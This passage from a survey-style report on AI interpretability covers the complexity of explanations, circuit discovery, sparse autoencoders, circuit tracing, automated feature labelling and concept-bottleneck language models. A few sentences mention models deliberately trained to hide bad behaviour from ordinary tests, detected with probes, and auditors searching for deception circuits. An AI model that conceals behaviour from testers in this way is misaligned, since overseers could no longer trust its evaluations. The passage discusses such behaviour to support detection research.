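| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard (NP) | Tractable | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ) |
| How many possible inputs with these values would get a "yes"? | Tractable | Hard (#P) | Hard (#P) |

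The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. In these results, whether trees or linear models are easier to explain depends on the question asked. The count in the last row can at least be approximated efficiently for linear models, but not for neural networks.

Finding the smallest change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, under standard assumptions and with limits on the precision of the weights. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "you would have been refused even if you had earned £10,000 more" and finds them as hard to compute as counterfactuals.

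Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers define by what people can understand.

### Explanations with a proof

Some researchers use logic solvers or neural-network verifiers to guarantee that an explanation holds. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of an unwanted result. It either finds an input in that range that produces the result or proves that none exists.

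To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all of the applicant's features fixed and release them one at a time. It releases her income and uses the verifier to check whether any permitted income would get the loan approved. The verifier proves that none would, so income can stay free. Releasing her debt would allow an approval, so the program fixes it again, and the same happens with her years of employment. After three calls to the verifier, debt and years of employment are still fixed, and together they form the sufficient reason. A photograph with 50,000 pixels would take 50,000 calls, or about 14 hours if each took a second. Each call also takes longer on a larger network.

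Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking that the output stays the same on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead pair a copy of the circuit with the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to prove that their outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of the examples. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input could break circuits that had passed the sampling test.

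They also distinguish several meanings of "smallest". Suppose one part of a network computes the right answer, and two others produce signals that cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit, so a program that tries removing one part at a time will keep all three. Removing both would leave a correct circuit with only one part.

Stronger guarantees that a circuit is small take more checks. In a network with a million parts, a search for a circuit with at least one indispensable part needs roughly 20 checks. A search for a circuit in which every part is individually indispensable can take on the order of a trillion. At one second per check, the first search would take less than a minute and the second more than 30,000 years.

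Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on vision models that verification researchers commonly use as benchmarks, so their results do not show that such proofs are feasible for large language models. Other recent work tries to reduce the computation the proofs require. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement, which means attempting a proof on a simplified version of a system and restoring detail where the proof fails. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) focuses on networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, which makes them easier to explain but less flexible.

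### The difficulty of finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find circuits. One version of the problem is to take a network, one input and a maximum size, and find a circuit within that size that gives the same output as the whole network. This is NP-hard, as are many of the variants they studied. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and many of the problems are still hard when an approximate answer is enough.

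Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. The circuit may also contain many unnecessary parts, but researchers can still use it to disrupt the behaviour and see what happens.

The theorems cover multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms a large part of most language models. Sparse autoencoders and the circuit-tracing methods built on them search for features instead of neurons and produce approximate answers, so the theorems do not directly determine how well these methods work.

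### What hardness means in practice

A hardness theorem is about the worst case. It means that no fast method can solve every instance of a problem, but the instances people care about may be easy. For example, Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that finding the best weights for a two-layer network is NP-hard even when the data have only two dimensions, yet companies train networks with billions of weights.

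It is much harder to tell whether an explanation is good enough than whether a trained network is. A developer does not need the best possible weights, and can test the network on new data to see whether the weights are good enough. For a neural network, even checking that a proposed sufficient reason is correct can be hard, according to Barceló and colleagues' results. A program can test thousands of random inputs and still miss an exception. Fast methods may therefore succeed on many practical problems without anyone being able to confirm it.

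Adolfi and colleagues suggest, citing experiments, that real problems are at least as hard as worst-case results indicate. In the experiments, existing programs often return circuits that do not behave like the full network. This is weak support for the claim, because the programs may just be poor.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute, but this matters less because approximate ones are often good enough. The error from sampling random orders depends on how much a feature's effect varies between orders, not directly on the number of features. But attributions tend to shrink as more features share the same total. An error of 0.003 is unimportant for a debt that lowers the score by 0.32, but it is three times the contribution of a single word worth 0.001.

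### Explanations too long to read

Faster computers do not shorten an explanation. Suppose the lender replaces its three features with 1,000 from the applicant's bank records, and a fast method scores them all. At two seconds a line, she would need more than half an hour to read the list, and would probably remember little of it. Even eight features may be a lot, since people in the apartment-price experiments predicted the model's output better from the two-feature formula than from the eight-feature one.

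Showing an explanation as an image can make many scores easier to read. Each FastSHAP heat map contains 196 scores, but a reader can see at a glance which part of the photograph it highlights most. Bank records have no natural picture, so explanations of them usually list only the top few features.

A short list can be misleading when many small effects add up. If the ten largest attributions total −0.10 and the other 990 total −0.20, the list accounts for only a third of the difference between the applicant's score and the average. She might correct all ten and still be refused. The lender could add the line "990 other factors: −0.20", which would be accurate, but she couldn't act on it. Grouping related features, such as all her card payments, would make the list more complete but less detailed.

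Finding a shorter explanation can also take more computation than finding a long one. When a decision tree rejects an applicant, the tests on the path to that decision are already a sufficient reason. Listing them takes almost no computation, since a tree of depth ten has at most ten tests on any path. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, even for trees. Researchers generally treat smaller circuits as more interpretable, and the strongest guarantees that a circuit is small also take the most computation. Even the smallest faithful circuit may have too many parts for a person to follow, because a network need not compute its answer in a simple way.

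## Whether methods shown on small systems work on large ones

A method that explains a small system may fail on a larger one because it needs too much computation, or because it relies on something true only of the small system, such as a short list of possible situations or a mechanism confined to a few parts of a network. To transfer, a method must run on the larger system, which is the easiest condition to demonstrate, but its findings there must also be faithful, reasonably complete and usable.

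### Agents in small worlds

Wells and Bednarz found only toy examples in the 25 papers they reviewed on reinforcement-learning agents. Three of the systems they describe show why the examples were small.

Hayes and Shah built a system that answers questions about an agent's policy, such as "When do you turn back?" Engineers first give readable names to the control software's actions and to the variables that describe a situation. The system then builds a model of how the software behaves, finds the situations in which the software takes the action asked about, and looks for a short description that covers them all. For a delivery robot, the answer might be that it turns back when its battery is low and it has no parcel.

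Hayes and Shah tried their method on a delivery task in a grid world, an inspection robot, and Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The summaries resembled ones that experts had written. But they warned that the method needs a limited set of situations and actions, and Wells and Bednarz thought it was still unclear whether it would work on anything more complex than Cart Pole. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid can be in 100 places. If it also has to track three parcels that can each be on any square, there are 100⁴ combinations, or 100 million. The annotations also limit the method, because a camera image has no short list of variables for an engineer to name.

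Madumal and colleagues worked with a much larger game, StarCraft II, in which players build bases and armies. They kept the explanations manageable by drawing a graph of causes. Its nodes are quantities such as the number of supply depots or destroyed enemy units, and its links are the agent's actions. When a user asks why the agent did not build barracks, the system follows the links to produce the explanation that a supply depot does more for the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

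In a test with 120 participants, people who saw these explanations were more satisfied and understood the agent's actions better than those given none. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly, which Madumal and colleagues attribute to the short time people spent with it. The test provides better evidence of usefulness than most of the 25 papers offer. It shows that a method can work on a complicated game by explaining only the broad strategy, but a graph of supply depots would not tell a player why one soldier had turned left.

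Verily, by Kazak and colleagues, checks whether an agent can ever break a stated requirement. For example, an engineer might require a video-streaming agent never to choose low quality when the connection is good. Verily examines every situation the agent could be in and, if the requirement fails, returns a sequence of events in which the agent breaks it. Queries took more than 40 seconds, which is acceptable for an engineer checking an agent before release but too long for a passenger in a self-driving car. The greater difficulty is that the method has to cover every possible situation, and nobody had tested whether it could do so for larger agents.

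Verily's test cases came from computer networking, where small agents can do practical work because a few numbers describe their situation. Dethise and colleagues studied another streaming agent, Pensieve, and used simple charts to find that it never chose certain video qualities, although nothing in its training data favoured the others. Researchers who wanted a harder problem mostly turned to video games, partly because DeepMind had recently trained agents to play Atari games well. Game screens are also images, so methods for explaining image classifiers needed little change. Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to find that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man was not tracking the ghosts.

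The time a method requires from people can limit it as much as the number of situations it must handle. Ehsan and colleagues asked people playing Frogger to say aloud why they made each move, then trained a network on the recordings to produce similar reasons for an agent. Users rated these reasons about as highly as explanations prepared by people. But the players had to stop after every action, which would be exhausting in a longer game, and the reasons they gave were their own rather than the agent's. Sridharan and Meadows did claim that their approach would scale, but their tests involved moving objects to a target location and following a recipe.

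### Agents since 2021

Research on explaining agents has since grown considerably. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers. Many replace the agent's neural network with a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to copy the network's decisions. A decision tree is a common choice because a person can follow the tests that lead to each action.

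The tests still include familiar small problems. The VIPER method produces a decision tree that researchers can check against requirements, such as never losing at Pong or never letting the pole fall in Cart Pole. Another group trained trees to copy an agent playing a version of Super Mario. Deeper trees played more like the agent but were harder to read. In a car-racing simulator, researchers found that combining many trees worked better than using one but made the result harder to read. They also had to simplify the problem by splitting each decision into separate choices about steering, acceleration, braking and gears.

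Saulières also describes a system for keeping aircraft safely apart, a task closer to practical use than games. It shows the tree together with the features that most influenced each action. Other methods group similar situations into a graph of the policy, and at least one relies on descriptions handwritten for each environment, much like Hayes and Shah's annotations. The newer work offers many more ways to explain an agent, but there is still a trade-off between making a summary readable and making it match what the agent does.

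Agents built on language models pose a different problem because nobody can list their possible actions in advance. Methods that search through all the situations or copy the policy into a small tree therefore have no list to start from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, stores its notes and calls it again until the task is finished. The agent's possible actions include any text it can write and any command it can send to a tool.

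The chapter on interpretability in van Duijn and colleagues' book mostly covers techniques developed for language models in general, such as circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. These may explain a single step of an agent's work. But if an agent books the wrong flight at step 40 because it saved the wrong date in its notes at step 3, an explanation of step 40 would only show the model correctly copying the date from its notes. Finding the mistake requires an explanation of the whole sequence.

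A method from 1994 may help explain large systems. Wells and Bednarz describe a program by Johnson that explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions by returning to the moment of each decision, changing the situation repeatedly and recording what the pilot did instead. This works for any agent that researchers can run again. With a language-model agent, they would also have to restore the files, websites and messages it had been using, and repeat each run several times because its output varies. The method would show which event changed the outcome, but researchers would have to look inside the model to learn how it processed that event.

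### Circuits in GPT-2 and Chinchilla

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block then processes the information at each token separately. Circuits in language models are often sets of these components.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small, a model with about 0.1 billion parameters. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model adds "Mary". The circuit they found for this task has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

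The main tool for this work is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the sentence, then run it again with the activity of one component replaced by its activity on a different sentence. With M as a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John",

effect of the component = M(original run) − M(patched run)

If M is 3.5 in the original run and 1.0 after patching a head, that head accounts for 2.5 of the preference. Testing connections between components takes many more runs, because there are far more connections than components. Barez and colleagues describe a shortcut, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all connections from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to find how each part affects the output. Edge attribution patching assumes that effects change in proportion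 to activity, so it can miss components that matter only in combination.

Patching also works on large models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied it to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and found a small set of heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer. These heads seemed to represent an option's position in the list, for example that it came second.

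That account worked well for ordinary questions labelled A to D, but when the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, position explained only some of what the heads did. The tools worked on a model of this size, but the researchers still could not fully explain what the parts they had found were doing.

Even small networks can be hard to explain correctly. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain how small networks learn the operations of a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining them. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. A single published explanation of part of a large model should therefore be treated as provisional.

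Many larger models now also differ in design, using a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative MLP blocks, sometimes more than 256, and uses only a few for each token. Patching one layer can change which experts a later layer chooses. Researchers then find it hard to tell whether the output changed because of the component they patched or because later layers used different experts.

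### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A circuit of attention heads is hard to read when each head does several jobs. Sparse autoencoders try to provide better parts. The model's activity for one token is a list of numbers *h*, often thousands of them. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list *z*, which gives the strength of each feature, and then tries to rebuild the original:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

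ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts, over a large collection of text, to make this total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes the use of features, which pushes most of their strengths to zero. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern of activity it adds when its strength is 1.

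Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, (2.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder has three features: "loans" with direction (1, 0), "refusals" with direction (0.6, 0.8), and "dates" with direction (0, 1). Strengths of 2 for loans and 1 for refusals rebuild the activity exactly, and so do strengths of 2.6 for loans and 0.8 for dates. The training penalty on feature strengths favours the first description because its strengths add up to 3 rather than 3.4. That preference comes from the training rule and does not show that the language model itself uses this activity to represent refusals.

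The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, since lowering every strength a little reduces the penalty. Newer designs avoid this. One keeps only the strongest features for each token, typically between 32 and 150, and sets the rest to zero. Another learns a separate threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues report that such changes rebuild the activity more accurately but do not reliably make the features more useful for other tasks.

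A researcher interprets a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and proposing a label, such as "loan refusals". The label still needs testing on the language model. If it is right, removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's answers, and activating the feature should introduce it. Neither change should affect much else.

### Millions of features

Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature was most active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and on pictures of it. When the researchers raised this feature's activity far above normal, the model described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour and was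 not just a pattern in its activity.

In the same work, about 65% of the autoencoder's 34 million features were dead, meaning that they never became active on a large sample of text. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, so even a very large autoencoder can evidently miss some of what a model has learned.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When they replaced that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The features therefore captured a lot, but they left out much of what separates a strong model from a weaker one.

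More features do not necessarily solve the problem, and Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which features can mislead.

- A general feature may fail to appear when it should because a more specific one has absorbed part of its job. A feature for words starting with S may be inactive for "short" if the autoencoder also has a feature for the word "short". Someone using the general feature to detect such words would miss this one.
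- Features can split as the autoencoder grows. A feature for "bank" may become two, for investment banks and river banks, which is helpful. It may also break up into features that respond to a particular word and have no clear meaning.
- Training the same autoencoder again from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of the features. The common and clear ones tend to return, while rare ones vary.

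The last problem is especially serious for safety work, where the feature that matters may be rare. An auditor who reports that a model has no feature for deceiving its users might have found one if training had started from a different point. Repeating the training from several starting points and comparing the results would help, but would multiply the computation required.

### Tracing a circuit through features

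Circuit tracing tries to show how a model's features interact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each transcoder feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. To explain the model's answer to one prompt, researchers then follow these steps.

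1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention heads looked.
2. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features, keep the recorded attention fixed, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is mostly a matter of multiplication. If a feature has a strength of 4 and its link to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2.
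4. They remove the weak links, group similar features and label the groups. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.
5. They test the graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using an intermediate step that it had not written down.

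Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so the share might be lower for prompts chosen by others.

One reason for caution is that the corrections guarantee a perfect match on the prompt but explain nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that when researchers used the transcoder without the corrections in an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Holding the attention fixed also leaves out part of the mechanism, so the graph can show what the model did with the word "Dallas" but not why it attended to that word. The final test matters because a substitute can reach the same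 answer by a different route, so a path through the graph may not exist in the original model.

The transcoder also grows faster than the model it explains. With *L* layers, *d* numbers in the activity and *e* features for each of those numbers, it has about

e × d² × (L² + 3L) ÷ 2

parameters. For a model with 40 layers, a width of 4,000 and roughly 8 billion parameters, an *e* of 32 gives 440 billion parameters. Doubling both the depth and the width makes the model about 8 times as large and the transcoder about 15 times as large.

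Barez and colleagues estimate that training a set of transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 processor. That would cost less than $12,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour, and the transcoders can be reused for any number of prompts. Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for the largest models. Anthropic has applied it to Haiku, a model the company sells, but a university group would struggle to do the same, and few groups have published analyses that use the method.

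Looking for circuits among the model's own components takes less compute. Researchers used to do this mainly for a whole task, averaging over many similar sentences. In 2026, Wu and Barez extended edge attribution patching to single prompts written in ordinary language. This approach avoids the transcoder and the doubts about substitutes, but it finds attention heads and MLP blocks, which are harder to interpret than features. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in its target behaviour. The remainder may include backup components that take over when the main ones fail, like those Wang and colleagues had already found in GPT-2 small.

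### Labels written by language models

If about 12 million of Claude 3 Sonnet's 34 million features were active, labeling them by hand at one minute each would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use language models to label features. Bills and colleagues (2023) developed the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

1. One language model reads passages in which a feature is strong and proposes a label.
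2. Another reads new passages and, knowing only the label, predicts how strong the feature will be at each word.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A high correlation supports the label, and a low one can send it back for another attempt.

Suppose a feature has these strengths in a short passage, and two candidate labels lead to these predictions:

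| | She | repaid | the | mortgage | and | loan | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual strength | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | |
| Predicted from "types of loan" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "money" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.77 |

The narrower label correctly scores higher, but "money" still scores well, and the two would have tied if the passage had not included the word "repaid". The score depends heavily on whether the test passages include words that a wrong label would mispredict. It also measures only how well a label predicts when the feature is active, so a label can score perfectly and still be wrong about the feature's effect on the model's answer.

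Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. Many of the labels probably scored low because neurons often have no single meaning. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to label because they more often have a single meaning. More recent systems also label circuits, or let a language model choose its own experiments.

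Barez and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody notices. A language model can make the same mistake in labelling millions of features, whereas several people would make different mistakes. If the model that scores the labels has similar weaknesses, it may score the wrong labels as correct. An automated report can also look more rigorous than it is, especially if it omits the system's failures. If developers use the labels to improve a model that later writes more labels, an error could reinforce itself.

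They propose having experts check a random sample of the labels, for instance 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have approved. They would also run the system several times to see whether its labels agree, test it on features whose meaning is known, and plant misleading features to see whether it mislabels them.

A random check of 1,000 labels would estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, however many features there are, but random checks are poor at finding rare problems. Checking 5% of 12 million labels at a minute each would take 10,000 hours, and if 100 of those features were dangerous and mislabelled, the experts would see about five of them. It would be better for them to check the features that strongly affect risky behaviour first, provided that those features are chosen without relying on the same labels.

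### Whether anyone can use the results

A feature or circuit is useful if it helps someone do a task better than a simpler tool would. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's internal activity. The test included kinds of request that were not in the training data.

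The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. It was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not do the task well. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar requests but was clearly worse than the probe on new ones. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

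The result is convincing for tasks like this one, in which researchers know what they are looking for and have examples of it. Barez and colleagues also recommend probes for known concepts, and sparse autoencoders for exploring what a model contains. Probes need little enough computation to run on very large models. In a study that Barez and colleagues cite, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to detect hidden bad behaviour from the activity of models deliberately trained to pass ordinary tests. But Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activity, not that the model uses it. A probe also cannot find a problem unless researchers have given it examples.

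Exploration is the task that most needs features and circuits, and it still takes a lot of human effort. Anthropic said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding a circuit took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. A contract or an agent's record of a day's work would be thousands of times longer. Language models could take over some of this work, but in a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, AI agents investigating other models gained no clear benefit from tools that read internal activity. They did about as well by questioning the models and studying their answers.

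Auditors face an even harder problem because they often want to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend that the team report what it examined, for instance that it found no such circuit among the strongest 10% of components and connections. This would be accurate, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release would still need other evidence.

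## Whether explainability should be built in from the start

Models would be easier to audit if engineers designed them for inspection, because nobody would have to search a finished network for its mechanisms. In 2021, Wells and Bednarz found little such work on learning agents, but researchers have since tried to build readability into much larger systems, including language models. The trade-offs depend on the kind of data and on how much of the model has to be readable.

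### Scoring rules and additive models

Explainability is easiest to build in when the data is a table of meaningful facts. A sparse scoring rule gives points for a few of these facts and compares the total with a threshold. The lender might give 3 points for debt under £10,000, 2 for income above £30,000 and 1 for at least four years in the same job, and approve anyone with 4 points or more. The refused applicant gets 2 points, for her income, and can see that reducing her debt below £10,000 would bring her total to 5.

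A computer can choose the facts and points in much the same way as it found Rudin's three rules, but the search is slow because the points must be small whole numbers. Rounding the weights of an ordinary formula is quicker but can lose accuracy. For example, a weight of 0.4 rounds to zero, which removes its feature from the formula.

The rule is also coarse, since it treats a debt of £11,000 the same as a debt of £60,000. A generalised additive model avoids this by giving every feature its own curve:

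score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years employed)

The debt curve might be flat up to £5,000 and then fall steeply. Three charts show the whole model, and anyone can read off the three values and add them up.

An additive model cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of features. In the Shapley calculation, the applicant's income, debt and years employed had separate effects of +0.12, −0.30 and −0.06, and the model subtracted another 0.06 for her combination of all three. An additive model that kept only the separate effects would give her 0.36 instead of 0.30. Designers can add charts for pairs of features, but these can only approximate an effect that depends on three.

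For this kind of data, the loss of accuracy is often negligible. Rudin found little or no loss when predicting electrical failures and rearrests, although she advocates readable models and chose the examples. Photographs are different because an additive model of 50,000 pixels would need 50,000 charts, and the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a dog.

### Policies written as programs

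An agent's policy can also be written as a readable program. Verma and colleagues, whose work Wells and Bednarz reviewed, first trained a neural network to drive in a racing game. They then searched for a program that imitated the network, written in a simple language designed for the task. A line of such a program might steer the car towards the centre of the track in proportion to the car's distance from the centre.

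The program steered more smoothly than the network but drove slower laps. Whether the slower speed is a drawback depends on the use, since a passenger might prefer the smoother ride. Verma and colleagues described the program as human-readable source code, but they had not tested how well people understood it or whether it helped them find faults.

A decision tree trained to copy a lender's network can be used to explain the network or to replace it. Rudin's objection to inaccurate copies applies if the lender keeps the network and uses the tree to explain it. If the lender replaces the network with the tree, the tree shows exactly how decisions are made, and any differences from the network matter only if they make the decisions worse.

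Some designs make only part of the agent readable. Lyu and colleagues combined a symbolic planner with neural networks that carry out each step of the plan. Their agent learned from less data on a simulated taxi task and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but an expert had to supply the symbols. Yang and colleagues gave an Atari agent a module that picks out the important regions of the screen. Their agent outscored the best existing ones, so the module did not appear to reduce performance. It reveals much less than a program does, because it shows which regions the agent focuses on but not why it chooses a move.

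### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model extends the idea to images and text. One network converts the input into ratings for concepts that people have named, and a second, simpler stage makes the prediction from those ratings alone:

input → named concepts → output

Suppose the lender's model reads an applicant's letters and bank statements and rates three concepts from 0 to 1. It gives her 0.9 for regular income, 0.8 for heavy debt and 0.1 for missed payments. The second stage calculates

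0.50 + (0.20 × 0.9) − (0.40 × 0.8) − (0.50 × 0.1) = 0.31

and refuses the loan. A loan officer who knows that she has just repaid most of the debt can change 0.8 to 0.1, which raises the score to 0.59. But the officer cannot see how the first network got from the bank statements to 0.8.

Training needs examples with labels for the concepts as well as the right answers, and it combines two losses:

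total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss measures errors in the final answer, and the concept loss measures how far the ratings are from the labels. Without the concept loss, the network could use the slot called "heavy debt" for anything that improved its predictions.

Even with both losses, a slot can carry hidden information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic would still be correct, but the concept's name would describe only part of what it encodes. Researchers call this problem "concept leakage". One remedy is to train the second stage on the true labels instead of the first network's ratings, so that it can't learn to use the hidden information.

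The main threat to accuracy is a missing concept. If the lender's three concepts leave out something that predicts repayment, no training can get that information through the bottleneck without leakage. Later designs add an unnamed channel for whatever the named concepts miss. This recovers accuracy, but the more the model uses that channel, the less of its reasoning people can follow.

### A language model with a concept layer

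Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs present Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, led the sanity checks for saliency maps. If the paper's claims hold, readable design can work for language models of this size as well as for tabular data and small agents.

A language model needs far more concepts than people could label by hand, so the researchers automated the work.

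1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model wrote tags for each passage.
2. A program grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded those that another automated check found incoherent. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,700 concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts, then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text.

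Errors at any step end up in the labels that Steerling learns from. An AI judge gave the smaller model's labels on new passages an average rating of 2.94 out of 5. The researchers counted a rating of 2 as a success, meaning the concept was at least minimally present.

Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns to fill in masked tokens during training and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. The researchers chose this design partly to make the model easier to explain. Because its training text contained masked tokens, masking a word to test how much it mattered avoids the unnatural inputs that weaken other deletion tests.

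The concept layer comes after the main network, just before the model scores each possible next token. It splits the network's final activity into three parts:

activity = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a direction, like a feature in a sparse autoencoder, but the model learns these directions during its own training and uses them to produce its output. The last step is linear, so each token's score is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If "home loans" has a strength of 0.8 and its direction adds 5 points to the score for "mortgage" per unit of strength, the concept contributes exactly 4 points to that score.

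Training adds three losses to the usual text-prediction loss. The first matches the named concepts to the labels, the second trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out, and the third discourages overlap between the two groups.

This arithmetic covers only the final step. The billions of parameters that determine which concepts are active remain as opaque as in any other language model, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. An auditor could learn that "home loans" contributed 4 points to a word but not why the network activated that concept.

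### What the concept layer costs

To measure the overhead of the concept layer, the researchers trained small models with and without it, on the same data, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that generate one token at a time. They conclude that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. Its share of the parameters certainly shrinks, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling.

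The experiments suggest that the layer's performance penalty was not growing over the range tested, but what happens beyond that range is less clear. The researchers fitted curves to estimate the lowest prediction loss each design could reach with unlimited size and data. For ordinary models, the estimate was 1.86 without the layer and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, this means the models with the layer would end up better at predicting text, which is hard to believe. The researchers suspect that the smallest models looked unusually bad because the layer made up a huge share of them, which made the improvement with scale look unusually steep. The estimate of 1.19 also has a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 1.6.

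Extending the curve for diffusion models to Steerling's size gave a predicted loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly close for such a large extrapolation. This result shows that Steerling performed about as expected for a model with a concept layer, but not how much the layer reduced performance. Measuring that directly would require training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer.

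The researchers instead compare Steerling with other developers' open models of similar size. Its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of theirs, although those models used 2 to 16 times more compute. They also differ from Steerling in data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs' February 2026 release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, made a similar comparison with models trained on 2 to 7 times more data.

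Choosing a diffusion model may itself lower performance, an effect that comparisons between diffusion models can't show. After its main training, Steerling scored only 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a training schedule that masked too many tokens. When they continued training briefly to test this, a heavy masking schedule left the score at 28.0%, while a more even one raised it to 41.6%. The concept layer therefore probably didn't cause the low score, but the masking was part of a design chosen to make the model explainable.

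Steerling is also less than an eighth the size of Chinchilla and far smaller than today's leading systems. Nobody yet knows whether 33,000 concepts would be enough for a model that encodes much more knowledge.

### Whether Steerling's concepts explain its answers

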